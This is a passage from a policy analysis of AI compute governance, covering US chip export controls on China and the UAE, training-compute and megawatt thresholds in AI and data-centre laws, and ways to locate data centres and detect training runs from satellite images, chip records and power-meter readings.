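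Memory may be a tighter limit than processors. In December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes as part of an effort to delay China's progress in advanced AI. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT could make enough of this memory in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Huawei would have to get the rest from stockpiles, smuggling or its own new designs. It has announced its own memory for the Ascend 950, and if that succeeds, the case for memory as the tighter limit would be weaker.

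Chinese local governments have tried to make domestic chips cheaper to run. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Companies had complained that these chips used 30–50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output. With the full subsidy, even a chip that uses 50% more electricity has a power bill 25% lower than an H20's at the normal price. The subsidy has little direct effect on computing capacity, because cheaper power doesn't increase the supply of chips. It may matter more over several years, as guaranteed customers give Huawei and its suppliers a reason to expand.

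Better algorithms are a more promising way around a chip shortage. Egan cites research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability halves about every eight months. At that pace, ten months of progress would make up for the CloudMatrix's energy disadvantage, and two years would cut the number of chips needed for the same result by a factor of eight. But American developers benefit from the same progress, so it helps China reach today's level sooner but not necessarily catch up.

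### Limits on speed and limits on quantity

American export controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100's 8-bit peak gives it a TPP of about 15,800, and the strictest category starts at 4,800. A second test divides TPP by the area of the silicon, which stops manufacturers from packing the same computing power into many small, fast chips.

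Neither test measures power draw, so a 300 W chip and a 1,000 W chip with the same speed and area have the same legal status. The density test affects efficient chips indirectly, because newer manufacturing processes usually improve performance both per square millimetre and per watt.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below the limits, and the chip uses more energy than an H100 for the same amount of arithmetic. It performs 1.48 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second and is rated at 400 W. Matching one H100's arithmetic speed takes nearly seven H20s, which together draw 2.7 kW instead of 0.7 kW. This would be a serious problem for a buyer in a city short of power, but one in Inner Mongolia could mostly ignore it. The H20 also has fast memory, so it is much better at generating replies than its arithmetic speed suggests. The United States began requiring licences for it in April 2025.

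Abundant power can weaken export controls that limit the speed of each chip. Such limits make computation less energy-efficient, but a country with spare electricity can compensate by buying more chips. Spare electricity doesn't help against a limit on the total number of chips or their combined speed, because the country can't get more computing capacity to use it.

The US government has since both loosened and tightened its limits on chips. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lets officials consider some sales to China case by case. It covers chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, so the H200 qualifies. It also ties the quantity a company may sell in China to its American sales. One hundred thousand H200s would match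 the peak speed of about 127,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than a fifth of Huawei's annual target. A single licensing decision could therefore add more to Chinese computing capacity than years of electricity subsidies.

### Sending chips to where the power is

The United States has the opposite problem, since it can get chips more easily than grid connections. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that data-centre space in the West was scarce. If a rule stopped a chip from going to Malaysia or the Gulf, Western data centres might not have room for it. Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

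The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, prompted that discussion. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips freely, and China and other adversaries could buy none. According to the researcher Lennart Heim, buyers in the remaining countries faced few obstacles to small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s, and could get ordinary licences until their country had received roughly 50,000. By Newkirk and colleagues' ratio, 50,000 H100s need about 66 MW, so a middle-tier country would have reached its cap before it filled the 100 MW site, even with gigawatts to spare.

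Larger projects needed a special authorisation, which required physical security, cybersecurity and a chip count twice a year. Collins and Bronk add that American data-centre companies would have had to keep at least half their computing capacity in the United States and put no more than a quarter outside the top tier. The aim was to stop rival training centres from developing wherever energy and capital were plentiful. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

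In the same month, the United States agreed to a very large project in the United Arab Emirates. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42 and starting with 1 GW. Egan reports that the United States would allow imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If these were GB300s, a year's imports would need about 1.6 GW, and the campus would take about three years to fill. Whoever sets the annual allowance therefore decides how fast the UAE can use its electricity for computation.

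Egan supports such partnerships but wants the largest training systems to stay in the United States and its closest allies. She warns that undemocratic, energy-rich states could otherwise overtake the United States in computing capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer a coalition of democracies that shares sites, energy and supply chains.

The United States relaxed its terms considerably in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, the list for America's closest export-control partners. Approved buyers no longer need a licence for each shipment of AI chips. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) lists government agencies, G42 and G42's subsidiary Core42 as approved buyers, and Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* names American companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and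 xAI. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that no other Middle Eastern state has this status, and that the Commerce Department gave Emirati support in the war against Iran as one reason for granting it. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States had received in return.

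The approval for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews it. Skadden gives the date as 10 April, while Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives 6 April. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and didn't know how the companies could satisfy it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake.

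Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials have indicated G42 plans to become mostly American-owned. In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its approval without restructuring. Either way, even though the Emirates can offer land, capital and gigawatts of power, the United States can still ask for control of the company that uses them.

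### The rules at the end of 2026

Chinese companies can also get around a shortage at home by renting chips abroad. BIS addressed this in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that about 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips. The new rule adds these requirements:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that qualifying American-owned recipients are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.
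- Shipments to the Emirates need a licence unless they involve only approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
- Exporters need a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

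Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These chips would need about 1 MW, so even the 10 MW site could exceed the limit with a tenth of its capacity. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among several sites, because the rule adds up data centres that share their computing resources. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users.

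The rule also covers chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator who later starts renting them to a Chinese customer above the limit needs authorisation. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Since the limit counts combined processing speed, a Chinese customer can't get more computing power by renting a larger number of slower chips or by paying for more electricity. The weak point is enforcement, because exporters have to learn from foreign data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers, and a Chinese company may rent through an intermediary. Holland & Knight note that if a data centre won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows about the prohibited use. That gives exporters a strong reason to ask,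 but the answers may still be false.

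## Setting a legal threshold in operations, chips or megawatts

The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies applies to data centres that provide more than a set combined chip speed. Most laws on the safety of AI models set their thresholds in operations used in training, and laws meant to protect the electricity grid set theirs in megawatts. The official can convert between these units with the method she used for the 100 MW site, then work out which sites each law would cover.

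### Operations used in training

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, among other duties. The amendments of July 2026 did not change this figure, as the consolidated text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary.

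California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Governor Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states apply their strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

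An earlier version of the New York law covered only models whose computation cost more than $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 18-day run of 10²⁶ operations on the official's site uses about 14 million GPU-hours, which cost $140 million at the $10 an hour in Carnegie's model. If rents fell by a third, the same run would cost less than the $100 million threshold.

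Developers also need to know which operations to count. California and New York count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU's list, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, includes generating synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training.

These details can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 10²⁵ to update the model during reinforcement learning. If generating the model's attempts takes four times as much computation as the updates, as it did for INTELLECT-2, that adds 4 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ with the attempts and 8 × 10²⁵ without them. California's wording probably includes the attempts, since they are part of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention text that a developer generates with a different model.

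An official can check the main part of a training run's operation count using the model's size and the amount of training text, without knowing anything about the hardware. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after 42 trillion tokens. But the developer usually supplies both the parameter and token counts.

Electricity use offers a rougher check on training compute. When the Commission considers designating a model, Annex XIII of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets it infer the compute from the estimated cost, time or energy of training. Under the cautious and generous assumptions used earlier for the 100 MW site, 10²⁵ operations take between 2,900 and 10,600 MWh at full load, so an energy figure alone leaves the number of operations uncertain by a factor of nearly four.

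### Peak speed at one site

President Biden's 2023 order, now revoked, set thresholds for both models and computing clusters. The model threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre with a network of over 100 gigabits a second connecting its machines and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second (Federal Register, 2023).

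The thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster are well matched, because a cluster at the reporting limit could complete a 10²⁶-operation run in 29 days at 40% utilisation.

However, the order did not specify a number format. At 8 bits, reaching a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 66 MW with H100s, 63 MW with GB300s or 22 MW with Rubin GPUs. At 16 bits, it takes about 132, 126 or 98 MW, respectively. The largest site that Epoch AI knew of in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, which put it well above the threshold at 8 bits but below it at 16.

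Requiring a cluster to be in a single data centre was a bigger weakness. The two linked 50 MW sites described earlier would each have a peak of about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so neither would count as a reportable cluster, although together they could train a model almost as fast as one combined site. The same problem affected a planned duty on American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a model counted only if it both took more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a co-located cluster of this kind.

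The export rule of November 2026 avoids much of this because it uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the same for an H100 at 8 and 16 bits, and adds together the TPP of data centres that share computing resources. It is the closest of these rules to a limit on the number of chips.

### Electrical capacity

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their energy performance. About three racks of GB300s reach that threshold, as do 50 ordinary racks at 10 kW each. The directive is meant to save energy, so it makes sense to treat the two alike.

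From January 2027, California will require reports from data centres with a capacity of 10 MW or more. Operators must disclose their capacity, energy use, PUE and on-site generation, among other figures, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers*. These are most of the figures the official needs for the building side of her calculation. The list doesn't mention the type or number of chips, which she needs to finish it. Mondaq's *Governor Signs Seven Data Center Bills* adds that whoever runs the whole facility day to day must report, even if others rent the equipment. The company that reports may therefore know little about what its tenants' chips are doing.

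Some measures to stop construction also set their thresholds in megawatts. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a pause on permits for data centres with a load of 20 MW or more, to last until November 2027. The Governor of Maine (2026) vetoed it. *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto* (Budion, 2026) reports that the House voted 72–65 to override the veto, short of the required two-thirds. New York's current pause applies above 50 MW.

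A high megawatt figure can also benefit a builder. President Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, aims to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 MW of new load dedicated to AI. This gives a company just below that threshold a reason to build bigger, whereas a company just above New York's threshold has a reason to build smaller.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a national moratorium, tries to separate AI data centres from ordinary ones. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it leaves undefined. It also covers sites above 20 MW that can either deliver 20 kW or more to a single rack or cool their hardware with liquid. Current AI racks draw several times 20 kW, so the rack-power threshold would cover them while excluding many older data centres.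 An operator could avoid both the rack-power and cooling criteria by putting a single air-cooled server of eight H100s in each rack, but the site might still count as running AI models "at scale".

The bill would treat connected sites under common control as one data centre, though its text leaves unclear whether a fibre link makes two distant campuses "connected". It would also stop upgrades to existing sites, which a pause only on new sites would allow. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June 2026 (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). The bill is unlikely to pass, as Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* reported when she and Sanders announced it. If it doesn't pass, it will lapse when this Congress ends in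 early January.

### The thresholds on one scale

The table converts each threshold into the power of a whole site filled with GB300s, under the central assumptions used for the 100 MW site. For thresholds in total operations, it gives the power needed to reach them in 30 days.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Site power | Time for such a site to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations, biological models | Revoked US order | 0.06 MW | 82 years |
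| 500 kW of IT power | EU energy reporting | 0.65 MW | 7.7 years |
| 12 million TPP | US export rule | 1 MW | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | 6 MW | 300 days |
| 10 MW | California energy reporting | 10 MW | 6 months |
| 20 MW | Maine's vetoed bill, Sanders's bill | 20 MW | 3 months |
| 50 MW | New York's pause | 50 MW | 36 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | California and New York safety laws | 60 MW | 30 days |
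| 10²⁰ operations a second (8-bit) | Revoked US order | 63 MW | 29 days |
| 100 MW of new AI load | US permitting order | 100 MW | 18 days |

A developer with more time needs less power, so over six months the 10 MW site could train a model that both state safety laws cover. In California, the operator would have to report the site's energy use from January, which might give the state its first sign that the site exists.

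The units also differ in who can check them and in the mistakes they cause.

| | Operations used in training | Peak speed at one site | Electrical capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Work done to make one model | Size of one group of machines | Size of a site's power supply |
| Who can check it | The developer, while outsiders have to estimate | The operator, or an inspector who counts chips | Utilities and permit offices |
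| Effect of better chips | Smaller sites can reach the limit | Smaller sites can reach the limit | More computation fits under the limit |
| If utilisation is low | No error, if the count comes from the model's size and data | Overstates the useful work | Overstates the useful work |
| If several sites share a run | Still applies, but is harder to check | Misses the run if each site is small | Misses the run if each site is small |
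| If the work is mostly inference | Leaves it out | Counts a site that trains nothing | Counts it, and ordinary computing too |

Low utilisation does affect the official's estimate if she has to infer the number of operations from hardware. Thirty days on the 100 MW site could mean 8 × 10²⁵ operations at 20% utilisation or 2 × 10²⁶ at 50%, so without knowing the utilisation she couldn't tell which side of the American threshold the model was on.

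### Training compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for thresholds of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More computation generally makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Developers can estimate the total computation before training starts, and outsiders can check it to some extent. Because large training runs are expensive, the threshold also spares small companies. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as the sole basis for deciding which safety measures a developer must take.

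Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. One of her examples was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the older Falcon 180B. By the usual count, training Llama took about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a fifth as many as Falcon. Hooker also noted that developers can improve a model's answers after training, for instance by letting it work longer on each question. She preferred thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

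Later events have strengthened her argument about small models. DeepSeek's V3, one of the leading open models when it was released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. By February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the threshold as undermined by efficiency, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output.

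The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to A&O Shearman. The amended definition has no such clause, so a distilled model can fall outside it even if it is nearly as capable as the original.

Legislators have nonetheless kept computation as the main test, partly for the reasons Heim and Koessler gave. According to Pinsent Masons, the EU Act's recitals state that developers should know in advance that a model will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It has to consider how early a developer can tell that a law applies, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. Few capability measures would do well on all three criteria, because nobody can test a model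 before it exists.

The threshold is still useful for finding the companies behind the largest training runs, but it is a poor guide to which models are safe. A regulator who treats a model below it as harmless would repeat the mistake Hooker warned about. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is a sensible safeguard, although it depends on someone noticing them.

Which way the threshold should move over time is a harder problem, because it depends on the risk lawmakers want to address. If they worry about a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, they should lower the threshold as algorithms improve, because developers will need less computation to build a model with that ability. Unfamiliar risks from the most advanced models call for raising it as the largest runs grow. California's review has to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier",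 which suggests a higher threshold. But the legislature acknowledged in the same law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

The laws also differ in their procedures for changing the threshold. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold by delegated act, without a new law. In California, the department can only advise, according to a State Assembly analysis of the bill, and the Legislature has to make any change. New York's new AI office will recommend changes to the threshold in annual reports from 2028.

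### Using power as the test

A regulator might set the threshold in megawatts to avoid disputes over operations. Utilities already meter the electricity they deliver, and builders usually have to state a site's expected load long before any chips arrive. On-site turbines make a site's power harder to measure, but they generally need their own permits. Megawatts are the right unit for a law about the burden on the grid, because the grid has to supply the same power whatever the computers are doing.

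Megawatts are a poor unit for setting a threshold in a law about AI models. A 20 MW limit with no test of use or rack density would cover a bank's data centre as well as an AI developer's. A developer could avoid the limit by building five 19 MW sites, which together have nearly the capacity of one 100 MW site, or by installing more efficient chips at a single site below the limit.

A power threshold works better for deciding which sites must report than for deciding which models to regulate. A regulator could require every site above 10 MW to report the type and number of its accelerators and who rents them, then set duties on models by the number of operations used to train them. Reporting would add little work for operators, who already have the information. The rule would miss a developer who used many sites below 10 MW, so the regulator would still want records of chip sales.

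### Five years of better chips

Epoch AI estimates that leading accelerators become about 40% more efficient each year. At that rate, they would perform 1.4⁵, or 5.4, times as many operations per joule after five years. The table assumes that new chips replace the old ones and that PUE, overhead and utilisation stay the same. The last column shows a slower trend, in case easy efficiency gains run out.

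| | 2026 | 2031, at 40% a year | 2031, at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule, compared with 2026 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Time for the 10 MW site to reach 10²⁵ operations | 18 days | 3.4 days | 7 days |
| Time for the 10 MW site to reach 10²⁶ operations | 6 months | 34 days | 73 days |
| Time for the 100 MW site to reach 10²⁶ operations | 18 days | 3.4 days | 7 days |
| Site power for a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second | 63 MW | 12 MW | 25 MW |
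| Power limit with the same computing capacity as 100 MW in 2026 | 100 MW | 19 MW | 40 MW |

Real progress will be less smooth. On the figures used earlier, moving from the GB300 to Rubin, a single generation, raises a site's peak 8-bit performance to 2.8 times its previous level at the same power, but its 16-bit peak to only 1.3 times. A threshold in operations per second could therefore become outdated within two years if it didn't specify the number format.

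On the faster trend, a legislature would have to cut a power limit by 29% every year to keep it tied to the same amount of computing. New York's 50 MW would become 9 MW by 2031, and the 20 MW in Sanders's bill less than 4 MW. An ordinary data centre reaches 4 MW with about 300 racks, so the lower limit would cover more and more buildings that have nothing to do with AI.

A limit on training operations doesn't need this correction, because 10²⁶ operations are the same amount of arithmetic on any chip. Better algorithms affect it more. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, the trend that Egan cites, it will fall by a factor of about 180 in five years. A model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then need only 5.5 × 10²³, far below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The 10 MW site could train it in under five hours with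 2031 chips. Five years is a long time to extend such a trend, but even if algorithms improved at half that rate, the model would need about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, still below the EU's threshold.

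## Finding data centres and checking their use by their power draw

A legal threshold has little effect if officials cannot find the sites above it or check what they are doing. To find an undeclared site, officials have to distinguish it from all the other buildings that use a lot of electricity. At a declared site, they know the address and may be able to install a meter, but they still have to work out what the chips are computing.

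Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on chips that inspectors already monitor than on tracking new chips or looking for hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as sites get smaller.

### What gives a data centre away

The most distinctive feature of a large data centre is its outdoor cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how distinctive it is at three sizes of site. The last column gives Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates, which probably miss some company-owned and Chinese sites.

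| Size of site | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 H100-equivalents, about 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

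A 10 MW data centre stands out because it has more cooling equipment than most buildings of its size. It needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and just 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A cluster of 100 H100s is harder to spot because it fits in a 12-metre container that looks much like any other building with air conditioning.

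Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that maps Epoch AI's data, explains that researchers find candidate sites in company announcements, permits and grid-connection queues. They then estimate each site's capacity from the size of its buildings, cooling equipment and substation. An ordinary photograph may not show whether a finished site is running. DataCentreNews UK reports that the satellite company SatVu claims its thermal images can show this by day or night, at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

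Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures, but these also show only the outside of a building. Flying over it requires permission, which a government with something to hide would refuse.

Large projects also involve many people who might reveal them. Epoch AI reports that about 3,000 people were working at Stargate Abilene in July 2025. A small site needs fewer workers and generates fewer permits and sales records.

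A utility can search its records for customers whose demand hardly changes between day and night. Training makes a data centre's power draw swing rapidly, but a meter that records 15-minute averages doesn't show this. A steady 10 MW load is easy to notice but hard to identify, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, which is not far below that of a 100 MW data centre. Millions of ordinary US businesses have demand similar to that of a 0.1 MW data centre.

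Satellite images and utility records work better together because they fail for different reasons. For example, a data centre may look like a warehouse from above, but utility records can show that it uses far more electricity than a warehouse would.

### How firm the 10 MW limit is

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 MW are mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They test this mainly with a program for recognising data centres that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

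Four misses are too few to show where detection starts to fail, which could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how many large sites the sample contained or how often the program mistook another building for a data centre. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms, which may well be more than the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide.

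The 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, which shows that sites of that size can be detected. Smaller sites may also be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones. However, larger sites could escape detection if they are concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

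The limit applies to heat, so more computing power can escape notice as chips become more efficient. Under the central assumptions used for the 100 MW site, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 12 MW with GB300s but about 4.4 MW with Nvidia's next chip, Rubin. A regulator who relies on satellites can therefore expect the limit, counted in H100-equivalents, to rise every few years.

### Treaty thresholds below the limit

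Four of the eight proposals set thresholds, and most of these are too low for satellites to enforce. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations. The other three also limit hardware: Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and a 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues. The table converts the hardware limits into site power, assuming they refer to peak 8-bit speed and that the site uses GB300s, except in the last row.

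| Proposal | What the threshold triggers | Threshold | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Ban | 10²⁰ operations a second | 63 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban | 10¹⁹ operations a second | 6 MW |
| Aguirre | Licence | 10¹⁸ operations a second | 0.6 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence | 10¹⁷ operations a second | 0.06 MW |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring | 16 H100s | 0.02 MW |

Only Aguirre's ban has a threshold clearly above the 10 MW limit. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor groups of chips that need about 20 kW, a five-hundredth of that limit. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which a hundred H100s at 40% utilisation would reach in about five months.

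Koopmanschap and Barten think such thresholds could still work, because an agreement could also control chips at the factory. Few companies can make advanced accelerators, so inspectors could follow each new chip from production to a monitored site. They would then need to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

That problem might shrink with time. If the computing power of new chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, chips made before the agreement would provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power after one year and 16% after two. An agreement that restricted production would slow this decline, and better algorithms would let the old chips do more. Still, factory controls are more valuable the earlier they start.

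### What chip records add

Analysts using chip records start with a known quantity of chips and try to work out where they went, which is the reverse of a satellite search.

At the time of Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, Epoch AI had located the sites of 15% of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted worldwide. Coverage has since improved. Epoch AI's database had 13 American sites when it launched, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The first percentage is a share of chips, while the second is a share of computing power, which gives more weight to the new, fast chips that fill the largest sites. By either measure, the location of more than half of the total was still unknown.

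Many of the missing sites are probably small. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that it might miss obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. So the sites researchers have found are much larger than the smallest ones they could detect.

A chip's owner is easier to find than its location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace all but roughly a million of the remaining chips, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden site.

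The bound is weak on its own, since a million H100s would need about 1.3 GW, or 13 times the power of the official's site. Satellites would almost certainly reveal a single site of that size. Together, the two methods suggest that any large hidden stock of chips is spread over many sites or is not running.

The number of untraced chips is also very uncertain. Epoch AI (2026) found in April that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from its "Other" category, and the correction lowered the estimated world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about that much compute in total to remain unaccounted for.

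The records have other gaps:

- They show who owns a chip but not who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear to own far less than they use.
- Sales can run ahead of use, because Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the manufacturer delivers them, sometimes only to a server assembler.
- A company's purchases don't show which country its chips are in. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* partly fills this gap with customs records, which suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This narrows the location to a country but not to a building.
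- Smuggled chips leave no honest paperwork. Epoch AI relies mainly on public indictments and journalism for evidence of chips diverted to China, so its estimate depends on how many cases come to light.

### Recognising training from outside

Once officials know where a site is, they can ask to put a power meter on its supply cables. The meter's main advantage is that the operator doesn't control it. Software counters on the chips give more detail, but they run on the operator's hardware. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study by Rahman and Tajdari in which such counters identified training with 98% accuracy, but accuracy was only 43–87% when someone had disguised the most difficult workloads.

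Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a power meter could reveal that a site was training a model when its operator claimed to be running inference. The sign of training is a regular swing in power draw that repeats about once a second. Power draw during inference is less regular because requests join and leave the batch at every step.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a moving signal:

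1. Divide five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, relative to the typical strength in that frame.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies, subtracting points whenever it moves to a different one.
4. Raise an alarm if the average score along the path exceeds a set level. They chose the level so that only 1% of simulated sites whose main job was inference would trigger it.

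The simulated sites used 90% of their AI power for one main job and ran several small training jobs in the background. When the operator did not try to hide, the method detected at least 96% of the training runs, even when their rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

A fairly modest meter is enough, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as harmful, because the high and low parts of a one-second cycle then largely cancel out. A meter that filters out rapid changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. Utility meters that record 15-minute averages are useless for this purpose.

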